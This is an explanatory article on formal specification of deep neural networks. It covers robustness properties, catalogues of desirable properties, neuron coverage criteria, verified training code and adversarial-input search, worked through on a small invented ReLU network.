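# Formal specification of deep neural networks: robustness, adversarial inputs and the catalogue of desirable properties

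## What it means to specify a neural network

A formal specification of a neural network, also called a property, is a mathematical statement about the network's behaviour that is precise enough to be either true or false of any given network. An example is "whenever the input lies in the set S, class A gets the highest score", provided that S is defined. A property usually covers infinitely many inputs, so establishing it requires a proof, and running the network on examples is not enough. A verifier is a program that tries to find either a proof of the property or an input that violates it.

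The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces it to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the factorial. A trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so the same kind of reasoning applies in principle. The difficulty is deciding what to prove. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), found surprisingly little writing on specification even as interest in verifying networks grew.

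### The network as a function

A network with n inputs and m outputs is a function f from vectors of n real numbers to vectors of m real numbers. For a greyscale image, the input vector holds one brightness value per pixel. A classifier's output vector holds one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and passes the results through an activation function. The most common choice in verification work is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as relu(z) = max(0, z). Its graph has two straight pieces, which makes exact reasoning possible.

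An invented network, small enough to work through by hand, shows the parts. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, so every input is a point in the unit square. It has two classes:

score A = 2·relu(x1 + x2)

score B = relu(x1 − x2) + 1.5

At the input (1, 0.5), score A is 2 × 1.5 = 3 and score B is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the network predicts class A. The margin of class A, meaning its score minus the highest score of any other class, is 1.

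Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The probability of class i is exp(score i) divided by the sum of exp(score j) over all classes j. With two classes, scores of 3 and 2 become roughly 0.73 and 0.27. The exponential function is increasing and all classes share the same denominator, so softmax never changes which class has the highest value. A property about the predicted class can therefore refer to the raw scores and omit the exponentials.

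Training needs one more ingredient, the loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is given the correct label. A common one, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. For the example input it is about 0.31 if A is the correct label and 1.31 if B is. Training looks for weights w that make the average loss over N labelled examples small. In the form that Seshia and colleagues use, there is also a penalty R(w) that favours simpler networks, with λ setting its strength:

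L(w) = (1/N) · Σ loss(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λR(w)

The sum is an average over finitely many examples, so a low value is compatible with almost any behaviour on other inputs and with a few very bad answers on the examples themselves.

Many properties concern inputs "close to" some reference input. The difference between the two inputs is called the perturbation, and a norm measures its size. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. For example, moving from (1, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) is a perturbation of (−0.2, −0.3), with L1 size 0.5, L2 size about 0.36 and L-infinity size 0.3.

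The choice matters more than those three numbers suggest. Albarghouthi illustrates it with handwritten digits, images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For images of that size, the arithmetic for two simple changes comes out as follows:

| Change to the image | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.2 | 156.8 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

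Choosing a norm means deciding which changes to an image should not matter. The single dot is the larger change under L-infinity but much the smaller one under the other two norms. An L-infinity limit of 1 allows dots like that one, but as Albarghouthi points out, it also allows the all-black and all-white images, neither of which shows a digit. An L2 limit of 1 lets only a small number of pixels change drastically.

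### System, environment and property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard verification procedure as taking three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ. The verifier determines whether S satisfies Φ when it operates in E. If S does not, the verifier typically returns a counterexample, an execution that violates Φ. If S does, some tools also produce a proof that others can check. The scheme predates its use on neural networks, and *Sciduction* (2012) sets it out for verification in general.

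E is the easiest of the three to overlook. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2020), it makes explicit the assumptions under which the system has to work. For the code of a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system. For a controller, it might be a model of the surroundings, which react to the controller's actions and affect its inputs. For a self-driving car, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry doubt that anyone can even list all the variables of rush-hour traffic that E would need. The usual remedy is an environment model that allows more behaviour than can really occur, but here it would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice.

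When the system is a single network and nothing else, E shrinks to a condition on the inputs. That condition is the precondition P, and the condition that the outputs must then meet is the postcondition Q. The property has the form

for every x: if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds.

On the invented network, let P be "x1 is at least 0.8 and x2 is at least 0.25", within the unit square, and let Q be "score A is higher than score B". We can prove that P implies Q by considering two cases. Inside the unit square x1 + x2 is never negative, so score A is 2(x1 + x2). Where x1 ≥ x2, score A exceeds score B by x1 + 3·x2 − 1.5, which is at least 0.8 + 0.75 − 1.5 = 0.05. Where x1 < x2, score B is 1.5 and score A is above 3.2. Score A is therefore higher at all of the infinitely many points that P allows. Each ReLU can be split into two linear cases in this way, which is why, as *Formal Mechanistic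 Interpretability* (2026) notes, verifiers can solve the problem exactly when the network and both conditions are piecewise linear.

Loosening the precondition slightly, to "x2 is at least 0.2", makes the property false. The point (0.8, 0.2) is a counterexample, because score A is 2.0 there and score B is 2.1. But the violations fill only a small triangle in one corner, about 1% of the allowed region. A tester who drew 100 inputs at random from that region would have about a 35% chance of seeing them all pass, even though the property is false.

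A test checks one input. Falsification searches for an input that violates the property, usually by moving towards likely violations. On the loosened property, a search that kept lowering the margin of A would quickly reach (0.8, 0.2), which random sampling might well miss. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry count this best-effort search as formal verification in a broad sense, because it starts from a formal property, and they report practical uses in the car industry. Others call it "semi-formal". Falsification finds real faults, but a search that finds no violation does not prove that the property holds, which is easy to forget when the search is called verification.

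Verifiers also look for counterexamples, but they can establish that none exists. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) formulates the query as most tools do, as a search for an allowed x whose output violates the postcondition. If the query is unsatisfiable, no such x exists and the property holds. If it is satisfiable, the tool returns such an x. Incomplete verifiers may stop without either answer. Because the query describes a violation, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, like many tools, writes the output condition as the set of *unsafe* outputs, which can confuse newcomers because it is the negation of the postcondition.

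### Why the full specification is usually missing

Turing could prove his factorial routine correct because the factorial already had a mathematical definition. Nobody has a comparable definition of "this image contains a pedestrian", which is why engineers train a network on examples. Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need the network.

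The lack of a complete specification is a practical problem for safety engineering. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, assumes that developers have completely specified each component's safety requirements and can check every refinement against them. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, calculated how many of the standard's recommended methods still apply when that assumption fails, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain applicable, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods remain applicable but only 26% of the verification methods do. The 26% figure partly reflects the standard's reliance on people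 reading code in inspections and walkthroughs, so it is a poor guide to what an automated verifier could do. Automation is less likely to make up for a missing specification, because an automated verifier needs one too.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that the training set can't serve as the specification. A training set is finite, nobody can guarantee that it represents the inputs the vehicle will meet, and the dangerous cases are often the rare ones. A specification is valuable for safety because it covers a whole range of cases, possibly infinitely many. Good performance on the training set also doesn't verify the network, because training fits the network to that set.

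Engineers can still write down parts of what they want. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example that if a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, engineers can use that fact to filter out false detections. The condition is necessary but far from sufficient, since a letterbox is also less than 9 feet tall. Most properties that people verify for perception networks are partial in this way. The best known is robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input leave the prediction unchanged, but researchers have proposed many others.

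A network can satisfy a partial property and still be useless. One that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust, and it also satisfies the property that no reported pedestrian is 10 feet tall. So a proof of such a property rules out one kind of failure, and accuracy still has to be measured in the ordinary way. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) explains the field's focus on robustness around individual inputs by noting that it stays well defined for images and text, where a specification of the actual task is often impractical or impossible to write. That is a good reason to start with robustness, but the properties people can express may not be the ones that matter most for safety.

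*Sciduction* already noted in 2012 that specifications in industrial practice are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent. For perception, though, more effort would not obviously produce a complete specification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry therefore suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system that contains the network and leaving the network's own task unspecified. How much this helps depends on what the network is used for.

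### Four uses of a network

Seshia and colleagues distinguish four common arrangements, and the line between S and E falls in a different place in each.

In the first, the network does perception inside a larger control loop. Their example is an automatic emergency braking system, in which the network detects and classifies objects in camera images and a controller acts on its output. The car's movement then changes the images the camera captures next. Specifying the network's task here is "very hard, if not impossible", in their words, but it is easy to require that the car keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) analyses the perception component within the closed loop, against a requirement on the system. A verifier then has to deal with a model of the car and the road as well as the network, and a requirement on the car does not by itself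 yield one for the network.

End-to-end control removes the separate controller. In an experimental self-driving system from Nvidia, a network maps sensor data directly to control decisions. The requirement on the car can stay the same, but the system no longer has an intermediate output, such as "obstacle ahead", for which an engineer could specify a separate condition.

A network that decides on loan applications works in an open loop, meaning that its decision does not feed back into its next input. The network is therefore the entire system under analysis. Nobody has a formula for the right decision, but the inputs are named quantities, such as income, so people can state directly how the decision should depend on them. For instance, they might require that a higher income, all else being equal, never turns an approval into a refusal.

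The fourth use is the learned program, a network trained to do something like sorting a list. Here complete specifications come back. Bollig gives one for sorting, which requires the outputs to be in ascending order and to be a rearrangement of the inputs. He also gives a network that provably computes the larger of two numbers:

relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2) − relu(−x2)

The last two terms always add up to x2, and the first adds x1 − x2 exactly when x1 is larger. As Bollig concedes, neither task is typical of machine learning, since neither requires discovering anything from data. A network is therefore least needed in the use that has the best specifications.

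Bollig gives a second network with the same structure as the first but less tidy weights. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). The first result is already a counterexample to the specification "the output equals the larger input", although it is off by less than 2%. If errors of that size are acceptable, the postcondition has to include a tolerance, and whoever writes it has to choose how large.

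## The catalogue of desirable properties

By 2018 researchers had stated many partial properties of neural networks, some explicitly and others only implicitly, in the design of an attack or a training method. Seshia and colleagues collected these properties and sorted them by subject and by the number of system runs needed to show a violation. Sorting by subject gave ten classes.

| Class | Typical formal shape | Example |
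|---|---|---|
| System-level | always: A ⇒ B | While the car is moving, it stays more than Δ metres from every object |
| Input-output robustness | x′ close to x ⇒ f(x′) ≈ f(x) | Slightly changed pixels leave the label "stop sign" as it was |
| Input-output relations | P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)) | Inputs within one set of ranges give outputs within another |
| Semantic invariance | x1, x2 in the same group ⇒ f(x1) = f(x2) | Moving or resizing the car in an image doesn't change the answer "car" |
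| Monotonicity | x1 ≤ x2 ⇒ f(x1) ≤ f(x2) | A higher income, all else equal, never turns an approval into a refusal |
| Fairness | Pr(approval, given group a) = Pr(approval, given group b) | Men and women have the same chance of getting a loan |
| Distributional assumptions | x follows distribution D | Images in use come from the same distribution as the training images |
| Coverage | for every item c on a list, some test triggers c | Every neuron is active on at least one test input |
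| Temporal | always: A ⇒ B within k steps | A network that monitors a machine raises the alarm within ten steps of a fault |
| Learning algorithms | average computed gradient = true gradient | Training code is right on average about how to change each weight |

Only six of the ten concern the function that a network computes. The other four are system-level properties, which concern the car; distributional assumptions, which concern the inputs; coverage criteria, which concern the tests; and properties of the learning algorithm, which concern the code that trains the network. The survey's treatment is also uneven. It gives more than half a dozen variants of robustness but only two short paragraphs on coverage, where Seshia and colleagues admit that it is unclear what sort of coverage properties are needed.

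They also warn that the classes are not strict partitions. Individual fairness, for example, is the requirement that a lender treat similar applicants similarly:

for all x1, x2: if d(x1, x2) < β, then f(x1) ≈ f(x2)

Here d measures how different two applicants are, and β is a limit on that difference. Global robustness, which requires a stable output for every pair of close inputs, has the same formula with a different d. For robustness, d is usually a norm on the raw input, so changing an applicant's recorded sex from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, which may well exceed β. For fairness, d would ignore that entry, so two applicants who differ only in recorded sex would be at distance 0. The classes are named for why people want a property, which is a poor guide to how to check it.

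### One run or several

Sorting properties by the runs needed to refute them is more helpful for checking. A trace is the record of one run of a system. For a plain feedforward network it is an input and its output, and for a car it might be everything that happens on one drive. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, so a single bad trace refutes it. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of traces a system can produce, so refuting it may take two or more traces. Confidentiality is a standard example from computer security. To catch a program leaking a password, a tester has to run it with two different passwords and see the public output change.

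Seshia and colleagues count input-output relations, temporal specifications and several system-level requirements as trace properties. Robustness may or may not be a trace property, depending on how it is stated. Take the invented network from the previous section, with score A = 2·relu(x1 + x2) and score B = relu(x1 − x2) + 1.5, and suppose we require every input within L-infinity distance 0.3 of (1, 0.5) to get class A, as (1, 0.5) itself does. The run at (0.8, 0.2) gives class B, which is enough to refute the requirement because the reference input and its class are fixed parts of the statement. If we instead require *any* two inputs within distance 0.3 to get the same class, neither the answer B at (0.8, 0.2) nor the answer A at (1, 0.5) is wrong by itself, but the two runs together violate the requirement.

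The extra run is necessary only because nobody knows the correct class of every possible input. With a complete table of correct classes, one run would be enough, because a checker could compare its output with the table.

Monotonicity and semantic invariance also compare two runs. Seshia and colleagues note that the hyperproperties in their catalogue are "two-safety" properties, meaning that a pair of runs is enough to show a violation. In theory, they add, this makes them not much harder to verify than ordinary properties. The usual method is to combine two copies of the network into one larger network that takes both inputs. A single run of the larger network is then a pair of runs of the original, but the verifier has to handle twice as many neurons.

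Demographic parity, the fairness formula in the table, doesn't fit that pattern, because it concerns probabilities over a whole population and no particular pair of loan decisions contradicts it. Seshia and colleagues call such properties hyperproperties of a probabilistic nature, and they put average-case robustness in the same group. They also include fairness as a whole, which seems right for demographic parity but less so for individual fairness, whose formula contains no probabilities. Distributional assumptions likewise concern a whole collection of traces. Coverage is mixed, since you can tell from one run whether neuron 12 was active on a given input, but the share of neurons that the tests activated is a total over many runs.

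### Coverage criteria

Coverage criteria come from ordinary software testing. Tests that never execute a line of a program can't reveal a bug in that line, so engineers measure how much of the code their tests execute. For a network this measure is nearly useless, because the same arithmetic runs on every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the systems they tested, one randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code. They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input, and

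neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / number of all neurons.

By this measure the single random inputs covered less than 10%.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, quote the original formula for neuron coverage, which contains the kind of error that formal specification is meant to prevent. As written, a neuron counts as covered only if its output exceeds a threshold t for *every* test input, so adding tests could never raise coverage. Coverage also depends heavily on t. With each layer's outputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the original test images covered 85.6% of neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75, averaged over eight networks.

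A test suite can reach full coverage and still miss an obvious fault. On the invented network, (0.8, 0.2) is a counterexample to "A beats B whenever x1 is at least 0.8 and x2 is at least 0.2". A suite containing only the input (1, 0.5) misses this counterexample. That input gives the two hidden neurons the values 1.5 and 0.5, so it covers both at a threshold of 0, without rescaling. Class A also wins there, so the suite passes with 100% coverage.

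Pei and colleagues also needed a way to recognise wrong answers without labelling the inputs by hand. They ran several networks trained for the same task and treated disagreement as a sign of error, which misses any mistake that all the networks share. Their tool follows gradients to change an unlabelled input step by step, both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate neurons that are still inactive. Users can add constraints, such as keeping pixel values between 0 and 255. The tool found thousands of errors across 15 networks, on average within a second per error on an ordinary laptop. One self-driving network correctly turned left on an image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

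These results don't show how much coverage contributed and how much the search for disagreement did. Pei and colleagues wanted coverage partly for variety, since a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same underlying fault. Others credited coverage with finding faults, and that claim has held up badly. In a preliminary exploration, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found adversarial inputs throughout the space that such criteria divide up, so the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of the neurons, and adds that there was still wrong behaviour left to find.

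One response was to use stricter coverage criteria. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs beyond the usual range. Sign-sign coverage measures whether a change in one neuron's sign independently affects the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) treats it as the state of the art of its time. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage. The stricter criterion requires more tests, but that alone doesn't make it better at finding faults.

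Harel-Canada and colleagues directly tested whether coverage is linked to faults. They generated 2,095 test suites with two standard attack algorithms, adding a term that rewards evenly spread activations and so raises coverage. Then they correlated coverage with the share of inputs that fooled the network. Of 64 correlations, 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative, though most were weak. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural-looking images. These results call for some caution because the attack and the added term had to share the same small perturbation. Average attack success fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight, and any additional aim would probably have lowered it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using coverage as a target, which is also how Harel-Canada and colleagues put it, but weaker evidence about coverage as a measure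 of tests produced in other ways.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, address that question more directly, using language models such as BERT and Llama-2. They enlarged test suites with either adversarial inputs, which change the model's answer, or noisy inputs, which don't. If coverage were sensitive to errors, adversarial inputs should raise it much more than noisy ones. The difference was only 0.32%. For BERT, the original tests already covered 99.9% of neurons at a threshold of 0.5, so coverage could hardly rise further. Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues built less varied suites from near-copies of a small share of the texts, and coverage ranked the suites correctly in 26 of 33 configurations.

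Neural Coverage (NLC), a newer criterion from 2023, adds up how much the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that its definition breaks two basic principles, that an extra test should never lower coverage and that the order of the tests should not matter. Ren and colleagues ran into both problems. A new test close to the average of the old ones reduces the variance and therefore the score. A modified version skips such tests, but its score then depends on the order of the tests.

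Coverage therefore seems defensible as a rough check that a test suite is varied, but a high score gives little reason to believe that few faults remain.

### Proving the training code correct

When a network learns badly, the cause may be noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical trouble, so a programming error can go unnoticed for a long time. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) presents Certigrad, a training system with a machine-checked proof of its central routine. The system and the proof are written in Lean, a proof assistant that uses one language for programs, theorems and proofs, and checks the proofs with a small separate program.

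The routine computes gradients. A gradient is the list of slopes that shows how the loss changes with each weight, and backpropagation computes it by working backwards from the output. Some models draw random numbers as they run, so their loss is an average over all possible draws. Software can't go through all of them. It computes a gradient from one random run and relies on being right on average. In simplified form, with one parameter θ, the specification is:

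E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

The equation requires the computed gradient to be unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true gradient. Here g is the graph of operations that makes up the model, X is the set of values at its nodes in a random run, and cost is the sum of the values at the final nodes. E is the average over random runs, and ∇θ is the gradient with respect to θ.

For example, a model might draw ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and have cost (θ + ε)². The expected cost is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. Backpropagation returns 2(θ + ε), which averages to 2θ, as the specification requires. With θ = 1 and ε = −1.5, correct code returns −1 although the true gradient is 2, so no single run can refute this specification. Seshia and colleagues remark that properties of learning algorithms tend to be trace properties, but the one example they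 give looks more like a probabilistic hyperproperty.

Selsam and colleagues used the proof as a debugging tool. In a warm-up exercise they write a program for the slope of log(1 + exp x) and get it wrong, as 1/(1 + exp x). Lean reduces the claim of correctness to

1/(1 + exp x) = exp x/(1 + exp x),

which nobody can prove for all x, and the right-hand side is the formula the program should have used. For Certigrad itself they started with a placeholder that returned zero and let the unfinished proof show what the code had to compute. Later they wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results. It was short and simple, but the attempt to prove it equivalent to the slow version exposed two errors.

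The proof exposed errors in the specification too. The equation doesn't hold for every graph, and they ended up with four preconditions:

- The graph is well formed; for example, every node has a unique identifier.
- The gradients that the calculation needs exist.
- The integrals behind the averages exist.
- The conditions for moving the gradient inside those integrals hold.

The two conditions about integrals appeared only after Selsam and colleagues repaired their axioms. To save work, they had assumed some mathematical rules without the usual conditions. This is risky because from "x/x = 1 for all x", with no exception for zero, one can prove that 0 = 1, and from that anything. In this case, the repair did not change the code.

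The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the program uses rounded ones. The proof also relies on the assumption that Eigen, an unverified library for matrix arithmetic, works correctly. The guarantee applies to a particular model only if that model is shown to meet the theorem's preconditions. Selsam and colleagues wrote a program to show this and used it on a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Training that model took 7% longer per pass through the data than in TensorFlow, a standard framework. The proof adds nothing to the running time, but writing it substantially increased the development work. Because the theorem is about gradients, it guarantees nothing about the trained network. Correct code can minimise a badly chosen loss and produce a network that is unfair or easily fooled.

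### Other catalogues

Seshia's lecture slides *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) replace the two classifications with four dimensions: system or component, trace property or hyperproperty, Boolean or quantitative, and purpose. This handles overlaps better, because individual fairness and global robustness can match on every dimension except purpose, and the formula they share doesn't have to be assigned to a single category.

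The slides add a new dimension, the distinction between Boolean and quantitative properties. A Boolean property either holds or fails, while a quantitative one gives a score. Seshia's example is a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart and earns one point for every time step that the pole stays upright. Boolean properties are easier to combine and suit formal tools, whereas scores are more flexible and suit training. Setting a minimum score turns a quantitative property into a Boolean one, but a controller that just misses the minimum then fails in the same way as one that drops the pole at once. The slides also move learning algorithms out of the list of network properties into their own group, and that list no longer has a temporal class.

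*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) sorts properties into three categories. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, depend on distances around known data points, not on what the data mean. Hyper-properties must hold for any input, including inputs far from the data. Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs mean. For example, a collision-avoidance network must never advise "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

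Their list adds equivalence, the requirement that two networks give similar outputs on the same input, which is useful when an engineer replaces a large network with a smaller one. It also adds confidence-based robustness, which allows the answer to change near the boundary between two classes. Their three categories don't include fairness, monotonicity, coverage or training code.

They also use "hyper-property" differently from Seshia and colleagues, who define it by the number of runs. The aircraft example is a hyper-property in their sense because it covers a whole region of inputs, most of them far from any recorded data point. It is not one in Seshia and colleagues' sense, because a single bad run refutes it. The definition by runs is more useful for checking, because the number of runs determines how many copies of the network a verifier has to analyze.

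ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a 23-page international standard, is much narrower. It covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. It includes guidance on process, which the academic catalogues lack, but omits the other nine classes in the 2018 catalogue. Robustness is the only class that appears in all four catalogues.

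## Adversarial input generation as a constraint and optimisation problem

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that researchers did not agree on what robustness means. Some researchers looked for the smallest perturbation that fools a network, and others for the most damaging perturbation of a given size. Dreossi and colleagues rewrote both as a single search problem. The network is the system, an adversary who chooses its inputs is the environment, and the property is that no input available to the adversary produces the behaviour the adversary wants.

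### The three constraints

Fix a network f and a reference input x. The adversary has to find an input x* that meets three constraints:

1. Admissibility: x* ∈ X̃
2. Distance: D(μ(x, x*), α)
3. Target behaviour: A(x, x*, β)

If some x* meets all three, Dreossi and colleagues say that the network has failed for input x.

X̃ is the set of inputs the adversary may submit. For greyscale images, it might contain every image with brightness values between 0 and 1. For the invented network in the earlier sections, it is the unit square. It can also be much smaller, such as when the adversary can tamper with only one of two sensors.

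The function μ measures the distance between x and x*, and D uses a limit α to decide whether that distance is acceptable. D is nearly always μ(x, x*) ≤ α, with μ a norm of the difference, so the constraint describes an epsilon-ball of radius α around x. μ doesn't have to be a norm, since it only has to return a non-negative number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm ball as a threat model, an assumption about what the adversary can do, and warns against treating it as a complete theory of which images look alike.

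The condition A is true when the adversary has succeeded. An untargeted adversary wants any class other than the original, so A is f(x*) ≠ f(x). A targeted adversary wants a particular class y, so A is f(x*) = y. Neither version needs β, which is a threshold for cases where success is measured by degree, as in "the loss on x* is at least β".

This is the precondition and postcondition form in different notation. The first two constraints together form the precondition on x*, and the third negates the postcondition.

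D and A can be almost any true-or-false conditions, so nearly every search for a single bad input fits the definition. That many published attacks fit it is therefore weak evidence that it captures something deep. The definition is useful mainly for keeping track of what each robustness claim covers. Anyone who claims that a network is robust has to specify three parts of the definition, and two claims that specify them differently are about different things.

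### Two optimisation problems

With α and β fixed, the problem is to decide whether some x* meets all the constraints in the definition. Dreossi and colleagues derive two optimisation problems from this by letting one of the two numbers vary. The adversary can fix the target behaviour and look for the smallest α at which some x* still meets all the constraints, or fix α and look for the largest such β.

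Both problems are small enough to solve by hand on the invented network, again with (1, 0.5) as the reference input and A as its class. Wherever x1 ≥ x2, the margin of A is

x1 + 3·x2 − 1.5,

which is 1 at the reference input. After a perturbation (δ1, δ2) it is 1 + δ1 + 3·δ2, so the adversary has to remove 1 from it to reach a tie. The cheapest way depends on the norm:

- Under L-infinity, changing both inputs costs no more than changing one. Lowering each by ε removes ε + 3ε = 4ε, so the adversary needs ε = 1/4.
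- Under L1, every unit of change comes out of the same budget, and x2 has three times the effect of x1. The adversary spends everything on x2, which removes 3ε, and needs ε = 1/3.
- Under L2, the best direction is directly against the slopes (1, 3). That removes √10 · ε, so the adversary needs ε = 1/√10.

| Norm | Smallest perturbation that reaches a tie | Where the tie is |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) |
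| L2 | 0.316 | (0.9, 0.2) |
| L1 | 0.333 | (1, 0.167) |

Where x1 < x2, the margin is 2·(x1 + x2) − 1.5, so the ties there lie on the line x1 + x2 = 0.75. That line is at least 0.375 away under all three norms, so the table holds for the whole unit square.

The admissibility constraint can greatly change the size of the perturbation needed. If the adversary can alter only x1, the first tie is at (0.25, 0.5), a perturbation of 0.75, which is three times the L-infinity figure in the table.

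If the adversary needs B to score strictly higher than A, an L-infinity perturbation of 0.25 is not enough because it only produces a tie. Any size above 0.25 is enough, so there is no smallest successful perturbation. One solution is to require a minimum lead. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) states the targeted problem as finding the smallest perturbation that puts the target class ahead of every other class by at least κ. With κ = 0.2, the adversary has to reduce the margin by 1.2, which takes an L-infinity perturbation of 0.3.

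The second problem is to find the lowest margin for a fixed budget. Within L-infinity distance ε of (1, 0.5), the lowest margin is 1 − 4ε, at the corner (1 − ε, 0.5 − ε). With a budget of 0.2, the lowest margin is +0.2, at (0.8, 0.3), so the network still predicts A. With a budget of 0.3, it is −0.2, at (0.7, 0.2), and the network predicts B. The lowest margin is zero at a budget of 0.25, which is the solution to the first problem.

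In practice, adversarial inputs are often found by maximising the training loss. With two classes, this is equivalent to minimising the margin, because cross-entropy rises whenever the margin falls. If the correct class is A, the loss is 0.31 at the reference input, 0.60 at (0.8, 0.3) and 0.80 at (0.7, 0.2). It equals ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when the two classes tie.

With three classes, the input with the highest loss can be classified correctly even when another allowed input is misclassified. Suppose one allowed input gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, and a second gives the correct class 0.45 and one rival 0.55. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second is misclassified. An adversary who maximises the loss would choose the first and miss the error. A threshold β on the loss is therefore a slightly different property from "the prediction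 stays the same", and a result about one does not automatically apply to the other. With K classes, a loss above ln K does guarantee misclassification, because the correct class then has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have a higher one.

### Why an attack and a proof answer the same question

Seshia and colleagues had already written down the first optimisation problem in their 2018 survey, in terms of the perturbation δ:

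minimise μ(δ) subject to δ ∈ Δ and f(x + δ) ∈ T(x)

T(x) is the set of outputs the adversary would accept, such as every class except the correct one. Δ is roughly analogous to X̃, but it restricts the perturbation, whereas X̃ restricts the perturbed input. For example, x1 is already at its upper limit at (1, 0.5), so to keep the perturbed input in the unit square, Δ would have to exclude increases in x1 for this reference input and permit them for others.

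For a fixed limit β on the distance, their decision version is

φ(δ) = [μ(δ) < β and δ ∈ Δ and f(x + δ) ∈ T(x)].

Here β limits the distance, but in Dreossi and colleagues' definition α limits the distance and β measures the behaviour.

Seshia and colleagues define robustness as the negation of φ. "Not (a and b and c)" is the same as "if a and b, then not c", so the negation is

if μ(δ) < β and δ ∈ Δ, then f(x + δ) ∉ T(x).

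The network is robust at x within the given limit exactly when φ(δ) is false for every δ. An attack succeeds, and refutes robustness, if it finds a single δ for which φ(δ) is true. A verifier that proves robustness has shown that no attack within the limit can work, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

For the example network, we use the L-infinity norm and let T(x) contain only class B. With a limit of 0.2, every allowed perturbation keeps x1 above 0.8 and x2 below 0.7, so the margin formula applies. Since δ1 and δ2 are both above −0.2, the margin is above 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2, which proves robustness. With a limit of 0.3, the property is false because (0.71, 0.21) is inside the limit and has a margin of −0.16. The strict inequality excludes (0.7, 0.2), whose distance is exactly 0.3.

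An attack and a proof at different distances can also together bound the size of the smallest successful perturbation. The counterexample (0.71, 0.21) shows that it is at most 0.29, and the proof shows that it is at least 0.2. Closer counterexamples and proofs at larger distances narrow this interval, but a failed attack leaves it unchanged. For a network too large to solve exactly, such an interval may be the best available answer.

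Dreossi and colleagues blur this relation once, when they discuss verifiers and write the third constraint as "for all x*, f(x*) = f(x)". Their definition is a search for one x*, so the constraint should not be a statement about all inputs. Their summary table has the more natural version, in which the verifier looks for an x* whose output falls outside a permitted set, and robustness means that no such x* exists.

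### What the adversary can see

Dreossi and colleagues call the adversary's access to the network a key factor in the strength of an attack. A white-box adversary knows the architecture and may also know the weights, the gradients or the loss function. A black-box adversary can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) splits black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the outputs include the network's scores, and decision-based attacks, where they don't.

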